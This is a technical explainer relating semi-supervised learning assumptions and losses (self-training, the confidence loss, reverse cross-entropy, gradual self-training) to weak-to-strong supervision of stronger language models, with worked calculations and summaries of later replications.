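# Which Lessons of Semi-Supervised Learning Carry Over to Supervising Superhuman Models

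## What semi-supervised learning assumes, and what is missing with superhuman models

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small number of labeled examples together with a large number of unlabeled ones. This is useful because raw data are usually much easier to get than labels. For example, a hospital may hold 200,000 chest X-rays but have a radiologist free for only one afternoon, long enough to label perhaps 100 of them as showing pneumonia or not. An ordinary supervised method would learn only from those 100, while a semi-supervised method also tries to learn from the other 199,900. The 100 trusted labels are called the seed labels, and the correct answers for the whole archive, which the hospital does not have, are called the ground truth.

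This shortage is worse when people try to supervise an AI model that outperforms them at the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Unlabeled inputs are still plentiful, but there is no equivalent of the radiologist, because nobody's labels on the difficult cases can be fully trusted. Several research groups have still tried semi-supervised methods on this problem. How far these methods carry over depends on what they assume.

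### The classical assumptions

In the standard setting, which Mey and Loog (2019) describe in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, the learner receives n labeled pairs (x, y) and m unlabeled inputs x, all drawn independently from one probability distribution P over inputs and classes. It must use these to choose a classifier h with low risk, which in classification is the probability that h misclassifies a new example.

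Unlabeled inputs give information about how inputs are distributed, P(X), but the learner needs the rule that connects an input to its class, P(Y|X). If the two are unrelated, learning more about P(X) doesn't reduce uncertainty about the rule. Mey and Loog describe a result from Seeger (2000) that makes this precise: if the parameters of P(X) and P(Y|X) are chosen independently, no number of unlabeled inputs will change a Bayesian learner's beliefs about the rule. The direction of causation also matters. According to Mey and Loog's summary of *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), P(X) holds no information about the rule when the input causes the label, but can hold some when the label causes the input. In the hospital example, pneumonia causes the shadows on the film, so unlabeled films could help.

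Semi-supervised methods therefore assume some link between how inputs are distributed and which classes they belong to. The smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together probably share a class, where "close" can mean close along a path through dense regions. The cluster assumption is that the data form clusters and that members of the same cluster share a class. Low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that this is equivalent to the cluster assumption because a boundary through a dense region would probably split a cluster between classes. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning* (van Engelen and Hoos, 2020) also treats these assumptions as closely related.

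The manifold assumption has two versions. In both, inputs with very many dimensions, such as a film with a million pixels, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The stronger version adds that inputs near each other along that surface have similar classes. Mey and Loog point out that the weaker version alone gives semi-supervised learning no advantage in the worst case. Lafferty and Wasserman showed in 2007, for regression, that a purely supervised learner can adapt to the surface's dimension and improve at the same rate as a semi-supervised one.

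When these assumptions fail, unlabeled data may do harm. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) warns that accuracy can fall below that of a model trained on the labeled data alone. There is no general way to rule this out. Mey and Loog report that Krijthe and Loog proved in 2018, for a broad class of models and under mild conditions, that the unlabeled points always have some possible labeling on which the semi-supervised learner does worse than its supervised counterpart. A user with 100 labels usually cannot check whether the unlabeled data is helping or harming.

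Two further assumptions often go unmentioned. One, included in the formal setting above, is that labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) treats this as the key difference between semi-supervised learning and transfer learning, where the two distributions differ. The radiologist's 100 films have to be a random sample from the archive, and choosing the clearest ones would break the assumption.

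The other is a known class balance, a rough idea of what share of the inputs belongs to each class. If 8 of 100 randomly chosen films show pneumonia, about 8% of the archive probably does. Class balance matters because a classifier that calls every film healthy satisfies smoothness, the cluster assumption and low-density separation perfectly. It has no boundary that could cross a dense region. In practice, the seed labels and the class balance rule that classifier out.

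### Self-training and entropy minimization

Self-training is the simplest way to use the unlabeled films. A model trains on the seed labels, then labels the unlabeled inputs itself. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) describes adding these guesses, called pseudo-labels, to the labeled data for the next round of training and repeating the cycle, often keeping only the model's most confident guesses.

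The known danger is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes, which reinforces them. Suppose four of the hospital's eight pneumonia films show a pacemaker. The first model may treat the pacemaker as a sign of pneumonia and label several hundred pacemaker films as pneumonia. The next model then trains on several hundred examples of this error, whereas the first model saw only four films that could have led to it. If this continues long enough, the model collapses, giving confident answers that are no longer related to the task.

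Entropy minimization works through the training objective. Entropy here measures how undecided a prediction is. For two classes and a predicted probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. The method adds the average entropy on unlabeled inputs, times a weight, to the usual loss on the seed labels, so that training rewards confident predictions everywhere. A model is typically undecided near its boundary. The cheapest way to be confident on most inputs is therefore to move the boundary to where there are few of them, and this is low-density separation again. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) groups the method with others that push the boundary out of dense regions, and adds a practical complaint: the weight is hard to set, since checking candidate values against a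 handful of labels gives very unstable results.

Self-training with hard pseudo-labels has much the same effect, because both methods push each prediction further toward the side it already leans to. This helps when the first model leans the right way on most of a cluster, but it increases confidence in the wrong answer when the model leans the wrong way.

### Two jobs for a seed label

Seed labels specify which concept the supervisor wants, out of the many ways to divide the same data, and help locate that concept's boundary. Unlabeled data can help only with locating the boundary.

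The clearest demonstration is a 1995 result by Castelli and Cover, which Mey and Loog set out. Each input is generated by picking one of two classes and then drawing from that class's distribution, so the unlabeled data are a mixture of two distributions. Castelli and Cover assume that the learner has infinite unlabeled data and that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that the unlabeled data alone determine both components. Labels are then needed only to tell which component is which class. Singh, Nowak and Zhu write in *Unlabeled data* that this may reduce to "a simple hypothesis testing problem". The classifier's excess error (its error beyond the best achievable) shrinks exponentially with the number of labels n, whereas the usual supervised rate is 1/√n.

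Rigollet's 2007 version replaces the mixture with clusters and assigns each cluster the majority class among its labels. With n labels, his bound on the expected excess error is 2 Σ δᵢ exp(−nδᵢ²/2), where δᵢ grows with the share of the data in cluster i and with how unevenly its classes are split. If the split is almost even, δᵢ is near zero and it takes many labels to identify the majority class reliably. When the learner must estimate the clusters from a finite sample, the number of unlabeled inputs has to grow exponentially with the number of labels to keep the exponential rate.

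A small calculation shows how cheap naming can be. Take two clusters that the learner has found perfectly, and five labels in one of them, each independently right 90% of the time. The majority names the cluster wrongly only if at least three of the five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With eleven labels the figure is about 0.03%. A mediocre labeler is good enough, provided that the mistakes are independent.

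Adding labels doesn't help when they all share a systematic error. If a single cause, such as a misleading instruction to all the labelers, has a 10% chance of flipping every label in the cluster at once, the majority is wrong 10% of the time whether there are five labels or five thousand. The result is worse if a radiologist reads every early pneumonia as healthy, because early cases look healthy to a human eye. The vote in the cluster of early cases then converges exponentially fast on the wrong label. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee concerns the distribution that produced the labels, which includes the radiologist's error.

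Burns and colleagues created both conditions artificially, using features that a language model had computed for a set of science questions. Students trained on correct labels corrupted by random flips became substantially more accurate than the labels. Students trained on equally accurate labels from a weaker classifier, which they could imitate exactly, barely improved on that classifier.

Real data also allow far more than two possible labelings. With ten clusters, there are 1,024 ways to assign two classes. The hospital's films may cluster by disease, but they will also cluster by the make of the X-ray machine and by the patient's age. A feature's salience is how readily a model's representations single it out compared with the other features in the same data. If the machine's make is more salient than the disease, self-training from a poor start will sharpen the boundary between makes,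 and every classical measure of success on the unlabeled data will improve. One method searches for consistent answers without labels, but a proof shows that arbitrary features can satisfy its consistency condition as well as truth does.

Outside knowledge can sometimes replace labels when naming clusters. Someone who knows that about 8% of patients have pneumonia, and who finds two clusters holding 8% and 92% of the X-rays, can infer which cluster is pneumonia. But the 8% is itself information about the labels, which someone had to get by diagnosing patients.

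### Three substitutes for seed labels

Researchers who study the supervision of superhuman models have worked with three replacements for the missing seed labels.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels all the training data for a stronger model, the student. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on ground-truth labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger student on those labels. The labels cover every kind of example, including hard ones, and many are wrong in ways that reflect the small model's limitations.

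Easy-to-hard generalization keeps trusted labels, but only for easy cases, where people can check the answers, in the hope that the model then does well on hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) define the setting as having a labeled set for a significantly easier task and an unlabeled set for the task that matters. They note that a method that trains on both sets is close to semi-supervised learning, except that the labeled and unlabeled sets "differ by difficulty rather than size".

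Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a pretrained model's best answers without external labels, for instance by looking for answers that are consistent with one another. The wording of the question can still suggest which concept is meant, but no labeled example confirms it.

| Classical assumption | Weak-to-strong | Easy-to-hard | Unsupervised elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors are rare or random | Lost: errors follow the supervisor's weaknesses | Kept on easy cases | No labels |
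| Labeled and unlabeled inputs share a distribution | Kept | Lost | No labels to compare |
| Class balance is known | Only as an estimate from the weak labels | Known for the easy cases only | Lost |
| Classes follow the geometry of the data (smoothness, cluster, manifold) | Still needed, in the student's representations | Still needed, and the same division must hold for easy and hard cases | Still needed, and the wanted concept must not lose out to a more salient one |
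| Labels name the concept | Partly: they also fit "what the supervisor would say" | Partly: several concepts may agree on easy cases | Lost |

The geometric assumptions remain in every column because no method in the table could work without them. But the relevant clusters are now in the model's internal representations, and they depend on how the model was built as much as on the data.

Class balance matters in practice because the confidence loss, a weak-to-strong training target that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own hardened prediction, needs an estimate of the balance to decide which predictions count as positive. In unsupervised elicitation, a method can separate two classes perfectly without identifying which is which. Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested find a direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones but don't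 reveal which end is true. To score these methods, the researchers picked the end that gave the better result. Outside an experiment, someone would have to specify which end is true.

Canavan and colleagues also drop a basic assumption that textbooks hardly mention, that every input has a right answer the model can reach. Every X-ray in the archive shows a patient who either has pneumonia or does not. Open research questions and political opinions may have no right answer, or one that the model cannot reach.

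In the weak-to-strong case, the naming problem is that a fallible supervisor's labels are consistent with two different concepts, the truth (with some mistakes) and the supervisor's opinion (with none). The supervisor's opinion fits the labels better, so Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited training data to imitate its supervisor exactly. They also expect the problem to be worse with superhuman models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

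### Students that may already have the answer

One difference from the classical setting helps the supervisor. The textbook learner starts with little beyond a class of candidate functions and has to learn the concept from its labels. Burns and colleagues observe that even in earlier work where the student was as large as its teacher or larger, the student began from random weights and had access to ground truth. A modern language model has already been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. If it can write complicated code, it plausibly also represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. The supervisor's labels then serve to "elicit what the strong model already knows", as Burns and colleagues put it, so they need to be good enough to identify the concept, but not good enough for a model to learn it from scratch.

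They have some direct evidence for this reading. One measure of how salient a concept is to a model is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's frozen activations. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on ground truth averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the whole model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained a probe on ground truth, accuracy was 78%, which closes 60% of the gap. Training on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to read off, which is consistent with the labels drawing out a concept the model already had. The probe still needed ground truth, so the experiment is not itself a method for supervising models without it.

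It is uncertain how far this picture extends to superhuman models. Many of the tasks in these experiments resemble text the models saw during pretraining, such as questions and answers on internet forums, and Burns and colleagues concede that this may make their results too optimistic. Humans could not have written examples of truly superhuman knowledge. A model might acquire such knowledge through other kinds of training and represent it in a form that is harder to elicit with labels.

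### Measuring how much a student recovers

To say how well a weak supervisor has done, Burns and colleagues compare three scores on test questions with known answers: the supervisor's own score, the score of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling, which is the score of the same student when it trains on ground truth. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor).

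A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

One of their smaller experiments makes a good worked case, because it avoids the worry about pretraining text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The students were linear probes on image models that a self-supervised method called DINO had trained without any category labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs, the probes trained on those labels, and a further 10,000 photographs served as the test. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The probe on the larger DINO model scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so

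PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%.

This is nearly the arrangement that Castelli and Cover described. Unlabeled photographs had already organized the student's representation, and the labels attached class names to it. Although more than 40% of those labels were wrong, the student became more accurate than the labeler. It was still 10.7 points less accurate than when trained on correct labels.

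PGR is a ratio, so comparing students by it requires care. In the same experiment, a probe on a smaller DINO model reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its PGR was 57.8% because its ceiling was just 63.7%, which left less to recover. The smaller model therefore ranks above the larger one by PGR, even though it classifies fewer photographs correctly.

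## The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

A student trained on a weaker model's labels usually stops well short of its strong ceiling, partly because plain training rewards it for copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this imitation with an idea from semi-supervised learning. They added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when those contradict the supervisor.

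### Mixing two labels into one target

Take a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Let w be the supervisor's label, meaning the probability it gives to "yes", and let f be the probability that the student currently gives. Plain weak-to-strong training minimizes the cross-entropy

CE(f, w) = −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f),

which is smallest at f = w. A student that minimized it perfectly would be a copy of the supervisor.

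For the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues also convert the student's own prediction into a hard label h, which is 1 if f lies above a threshold t and 0 if it doesn't. The student produces h and then trains on it, so h is a pseudo-label. The loss is a weighted sum:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h).

At α = 0 the student simply imitates the supervisor, and at α = 1 it trains only on its own answers. Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, then held it there. The maximum was 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They used batches of 32 examples and went through the data twice, so with 10,000 weakly labeled examples training would take 625 steps, and α would reach its maximum at step 125. The student starts with a new two-way output layer, so its first answers carry little information about the task. The warm-up lets the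 supervisor's labels steer the student toward the right task before its own answers count for much.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms add up to one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αh).

Every example therefore has a single target, somewhere between the supervisor's label and the student's hardened answer. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit (the raw score that a sigmoid converts into f) is f minus the target, so each step pushes the student toward the target in proportion to the gap between them.

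Suppose the supervisor gives 0.3, the student gives 0.8, and the threshold is somewhere below 0.8, so that h = 1. Plain imitation has a target of 0.3 and pushes the student down with a force of 0.5. With α = 0.75 the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825,

which is slightly above the student's prediction, so training pushes the student up. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and training pushes it down with a force of only 0.15. The direction changes at α = (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

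In both cases the student keeps its answer. If it trained on this example alone, it would settle at 0.825 or 0.65, and both mean "yes" with a threshold near 0.5. Had the student started at 0.4, h would have been 0, the target at α = 0.75 would have been 0.075, and the student would have become more certain of "no" than the supervisor was. Plain imitation would bring the student to 0.3 from any starting point, whereas the confidence loss would bring it to one of two values, depending on which side of the threshold it started.

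Once α exceeds 0.5, if the student favors an answer of 1, the target stays above 0.5 even when the supervisor's label is exactly 0, so no single label can reverse the student's answer. When the maximum is 0.75, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, so the supervisor has most of its influence over the student's answers before then. It keeps some influence afterwards because all examples share the same network weights, and labels on similar examples continue to change the student.

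### Older versions of the idea

Burns and colleagues describe their loss as closely related to entropy minimization, which Grandvalet and Bengio introduced for semi-supervised learning in 2004. The two differ in which examples they push hardest. At f = 0.55, the hardened label pushes the student's logit toward 1 with a gradient of 0.45, while an entropy penalty of equal weight gives a gradient of about 0.05. The entropy penalty is strongest on predictions that already lean clearly one way, around 0.8, and nearly absent on undecided ones, which hardening pushes toward a decision.

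At α = 1, the confidence loss reduces to the self-training method that Lee described in 2013, in which a model trains on its own hard pseudo-labels. Each example in Lee's setting has either a trusted label or a pseudo-label, whereas every example in the weak-to-strong setting has both a supervisor's label and a pseudo-label, neither of which can be fully trusted.

The mixed target resembles bootstrapping, a technique for noisy labels that Reed and colleagues published in 2014. Bootstrapping trains a model toward a blend of the given label and the model's own current prediction, so a label that conflicts with that prediction has less effect. Burns and colleagues accordingly describe the rewritten form of their loss as self-bootstrapping. They mostly changed the setting, since a pretrained student's early predictions are more useful.

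### Splitting each batch in half

Burns and colleagues set t separately for each batch, rather than using the more obvious 0.5, so that exactly half of the examples lay above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest student predictions got h = 1 and the other 16 got h = 0. Even if the student gave every example a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, half of them would get h = 0. In the example above, a student prediction of 0.8 would harden to 0 if most of the batch scored higher.

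This rule supplies the class balance that classical semi-supervised learning gets from its seed labels, and so prevents the model from confidently giving the same answer to every example. Half is the right share only because the researchers had balanced the data beforehand. They converted each dataset to a yes/no task, kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question in the multiple-choice sets, and randomly dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of the data.

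The same rule would harm training on unbalanced data. If 8% of the hospital's chest films show pneumonia, a batch of 32 holds two or three such films on average. A half-and-half threshold would label 16 as pneumonia, so at least 13 of them would usually be wrong, and with α at 0.75 those wrong labels would make up most of the target. For unbalanced tasks, or tasks with more than two classes, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the share of each class from the supervisor's predictions. That estimate inherits the supervisor's bias. A supervisor that misses half the pneumonia cases would put their share near 4%, and the resulting threshold would train the student to make the same undercount.

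It is less clear how much the balancing matters. It had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets but made a significant difference in a few settings. With simpler confidence terms, which penalize predictions near 0.5 directly, Burns and colleagues got negative results when the training data were highly unbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing. They consider the mechanism practical only for classification with few classes. That excludes most of what people would want a superhuman model to do, such as writing code or legal briefs, where the model does not choose between two options of known frequency.

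### Results on 22 language tasks

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on 22 language datasets covering ethics, sentiment, commonsense reasoning and natural language inference, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tuned their methods on the smaller models and eight of the datasets, and kept the largest model and most of the data for the final evaluation.

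Without the confidence loss, students trained on weak labels still did better than simple imitation would predict. Even with the weakest supervisors, they recovered more than 20% of the gap to their strong ceiling, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The confidence loss helped most when the supervisor and student differed most in size. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. Burns and colleagues describe the overall result as a roughly GPT-2-level supervisor bringing GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance.

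Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training. The loss also failed to help, or made results worse, on some datasets, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models scored worse than smaller ones even after training on ground truth.

Agreement between student and supervisor gives some evidence about why the loss works. After plain training, students agreed with their supervisors on test questions more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of their errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, a student matched ground truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. The loss also made the final result depend less on when training stopped, which matters because a supervisor without ground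 truth can't tell when to stop.

Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. The large students' predictions were therefore already moving away from the supervisor's mistakes, which gave the confidence loss good predictions to reinforce.

### EleutherAI's test with open models

EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student. It used nearly the same datasets plus a few others, 25 in all, and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect, leaving 21. The team scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which does not depend on a classification threshold. Because its computers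 processed one example at a time, it set the hardening threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. It used α = 0.5.

Weak-to-strong generalization appeared on all 21 datasets. The confidence loss (EleutherAI calls it log-confidence) beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of them. If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would win on at least 16 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. But one-sided tests that also weigh the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 (a paired t-test) and 0.079 (a Wilcoxon signed-rank test), so the five datasets where it did worse must include some of the larger differences. EleutherAI concludes that the loss may have a small positive effect at this scale, but that the evidence for it is weak.

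The team had expected the confidence loss to help little at this scale. Using rough assumptions about GPT-4's size and how compute grows with model size, it placed its two models on the original graph of results, in a region where the confidence loss had also made little difference. If compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as the team assumed, the student had about 256 times the supervisor's pretraining compute, whereas the largest ratios in the original experiments were in the millions.

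EleutherAI also tried several other ways of giving the student's own predictions more weight. An entropy penalty, which uses the student's soft prediction instead of the hardened one, was not convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Neither was a confidence-window loss, which trains only on examples where the student's prediction is still uncertain.

Next, the team used the trained student to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. They hoped that a second student, even if it copied its labels exactly, would do no worse than the first. This is ordinary self-training from a weak start, and two rounds of it brought no consistent improvement. The team also remarks that after many rounds the student would probably converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function had nothing to do with the task.

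In the remaining experiments, EleutherAI fitted probes to the strong model's activations using the weak labels. One type of probe gave each example the majority label of its 50 nearest neighbors, and the other was a regularized logistic regression. If the strong model's representations group examples by the true concept, such a probe should smooth out the supervisor's scattered mistakes. The team tried using the probes' predictions directly, training the student on them instead of the supervisor's labels, and removing the 10% of examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most strongly. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though the probes occasionally did better on individual datasets.

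EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is plausible for this pair of models, but it can't fully hold for the largest students in the original study, where the confidence loss tripled the share of the performance gap recovered. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not extend to larger models.

### Reverse cross-entropy

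A different family of losses changes how the student reads the supervisor's label. Plain cross-entropy penalizes a student heavily for giving low probability to anything the supervisor considers possible. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that this suits a strong teacher, whose doubts are informative, and misfires with a weak one, whose doubts are mostly noise. They swap the roles of the two predictions. In the notation above, reverse cross-entropy is

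CE(w, f) = −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w).

This expression is linear in the student's prediction f, so it is minimized at f = 0 when w is below 0.5 and at f = 1 when w is above 0.5. Like the confidence loss, it therefore rewards confidence, but in the supervisor's answer instead of the student's.

The table compares the losses on the earlier example, where the supervisor's probability is 0.3 and the student's is 0.8. It includes a product loss that Burns and colleagues also tried, whose target is proportional to the supervisor's probability times the student's. A negative push moves the student toward the supervisor's side.

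| Loss | Push on the student at 0.8 | Where it settles if it trains on this example alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | +0.025 | 0.825 |
| Product loss | −0.17 | Toward 0 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.14 | Toward 0 |

The gradients of the product loss and reverse cross-entropy shrink almost to nothing as the student grows more confident. At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient of reverse cross-entropy is less than 0.01, against 0.69 for plain cross-entropy. But both losses always move the student toward the supervisor's label, so they delay imitation, whereas the confidence loss can keep a student on the opposite answer indefinitely. Burns and colleagues found the product loss better than plain training on two language tasks and worse than their main loss. They note that it needs no threshold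 computed across a batch, so it might carry over to tasks where the model generates text.

Yao and colleagues compared the forward and reverse losses using models from the small GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models had to predict which of two responses people preferred, on one dataset about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. With the GPT-2 models, reverse KL divergence (which adds an entropy correction to reverse cross-entropy) beat forward KL divergence in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat forward cross-entropy in 10 of 12. On the harmlessness data, adding the confidence term to forward cross-entropy gave a modest improvement, while adding it to reverse cross-entropy gave consistently better students.

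They also prove that training with reverse KL makes the student better than its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, provided that the student retrains only its last layer, its possible last layers form a convex set, and one of them gives exactly the right answers. The third condition builds in much of the conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that it may fail in practice. They warn that a loss concentrating on the supervisor's confident answers could amplify severe errors in those answers.

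### Does the gain hold up?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, an overlapping team (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran the most direct later comparison. They trained students with five losses on the same two kinds of preference data, using GPT-2 models and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The next table gives the test accuracy with the confidence loss minus the accuracy with plain cross-entropy, in percentage points.

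| Supervisor → student | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Medium | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Large | +0.63 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium → GPT-2 Large | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 7B | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 14B | −0.38 | +1.70 |
| Qwen 7B → Qwen 14B | −0.35 | +1.30 |

The confidence loss did better than plain training in every comparison on the helpfulness data and worse in five of six on the harmlessness data, though several of the differences are too small to mean much. The two sizable gains both came with the largest student, which fits the original finding that the loss suits large students, but the same student did worse with the loss on the harmlessness data. Plain training already reached 93% to 96% accuracy on that data, so the student had few supervisor errors left to resist. On the helpfulness data, plain training reached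 66% to 68%.

Two mixtures of forward and reverse cross-entropy did better. One adds the two losses with fixed weights, and the other applies the reverse loss where the supervisor is unsure and the forward loss where it is confident. In each of the 12 settings, the better of the two mixtures at least matched the best of the other losses. Xu and colleagues add that the confidence loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up, which is a serious drawback when the supervisor has no ground truth to tune against.

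Their theory nevertheless gives a reason to want a confident student. They prove that the student's expected error is at most the supervisor's error, minus a measure of their disagreement, plus the entropy of the student's predictions, plus a remainder. Lower entropy tightens the bound if the other terms stay the same. But the remainder grows as the student moves away from the average of the supervisors that could plausibly have trained it. The remainder is therefore large, and the bound guarantees little, when a student confidently contradicts all of those supervisors, which is the case Burns and colleagues designed their loss for.

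Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted the confidence loss in *Generalizing Trust*, which used Pythia models to study whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass from supervisor to student. They set the threshold in proportion to each dataset's class weights, which avoided assuming an even split between classes.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed an adaptive confidence loss for image classification. It varies α with the confidence of the predictions, so the student relies on its own answer in some cases and on the supervisor's in others. This makes sense because, as in the worked example, the value of α at which the push changes direction depends on both predictions, so no single value suits every example. But the result also depends more on the student's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025)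 compared the original and adaptive losses with a new method on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. The new method had the highest average accuracy, 64.74%.

Using several supervisors is another way to get better targets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) surveys versions that combine weak models by boosting, by a hierarchy of experts, or by a Bayesian estimate that feeds into the confidence loss. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler version. They trained several copies of one small model on separate portions of the data and averaged their predictions. Students that learned from the average had consistently lower test loss. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, the part of the error that differs from one supervisor to the next. Bias was the larger part of the error, and averaging does little to reduce it because all the copies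 share it.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two company researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods on current open models. They reached a PGR of 23% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one.

So the gain is small and unreliable when the student is moderately larger than its supervisor, as in all of these later experiments. The jump from 25% to nearly 80% came from OpenAI's own models at a far wider gap in size, and the evidence for it still comes from that one study.

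### What the student has to get right

On a yes/no question where student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a fraction d of questions and the student is right in a fraction q of those cases, then

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + d(2q − 1).

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the student disagrees with it on 20%. If the student is right in a fraction q = 0.75 of those disagreements, its accuracy is 80%. At q = 0.4, its accuracy is 66%. The confidence loss makes the student more likely to keep its disagreements whether or not they are correct, so it helps only if the student's confident disagreements are mostly right.

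This explains much of the pattern in the results. There is no particular reason to expect a student barely larger than its supervisor to be right when the two disagree, and on a task where larger models do worse even with correct labels, q may well fall below a half. A much larger student whose pretraining covered the topic is usually more likely to be right than its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which trained newer open models with the confidence loss, found consistently larger gains on tasks where supervisor and student were less alike. Those experiments did not include a comparison with plain training, so the pattern may apply to weak-to-strong training in general. It still fits the formula, since two models that make the same mistakes have few useful disagreements for any loss to preserve.

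The condition is hardest to trust when the student can easily predict its supervisor, as a superhuman model probably could. Burns and colleagues simulated an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by reading it. Average PGR on these tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training. With the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although a few tasks kept a real gain.

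The way the loss works suggests why it gave so little protection. During the warm-up, the supervisor's labels still dominate the target, and a student that can read the verdict will learn to repeat it. By the time α reaches its maximum, the student's hardened answer usually matches the supervisor's. If the supervisor wrongly gives 0.3 to a true statement and the student's hardened answer is 0, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.075, and the student ends up more confident in the mistake than the supervisor.

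## Passing labels through models of intermediate size

The confidence loss helps a large student avoid copying the errors of a much weaker supervisor. Bootstrapping is meant to avoid such a wide gap between supervisor and student. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the strongest. The noisy-label technique behind the confidence loss is also called bootstrapping, but it is a different method.

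The idea comes from alignment research, and Burns and colleagues cite versions of it from as early as 2018. People would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use that model to help align a more capable one.

### Small steps when the data drift

Semi-supervised learning has a similar method for data that change over time. Suppose the hospital's scanner ages, so that its films get brighter every year, and the only labels come from the first year. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyzed an algorithm for this situation called gradual self-training. A classifier trained on the labeled year pseudo-labels the next year's films, a new classifier trains on those pseudo-labels and labels the year after, and so on. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each round as

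h_t = the f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over the unlabeled inputs x from period t,

where ℓ is the training loss and h_0 is the classifier trained on the labeled data.

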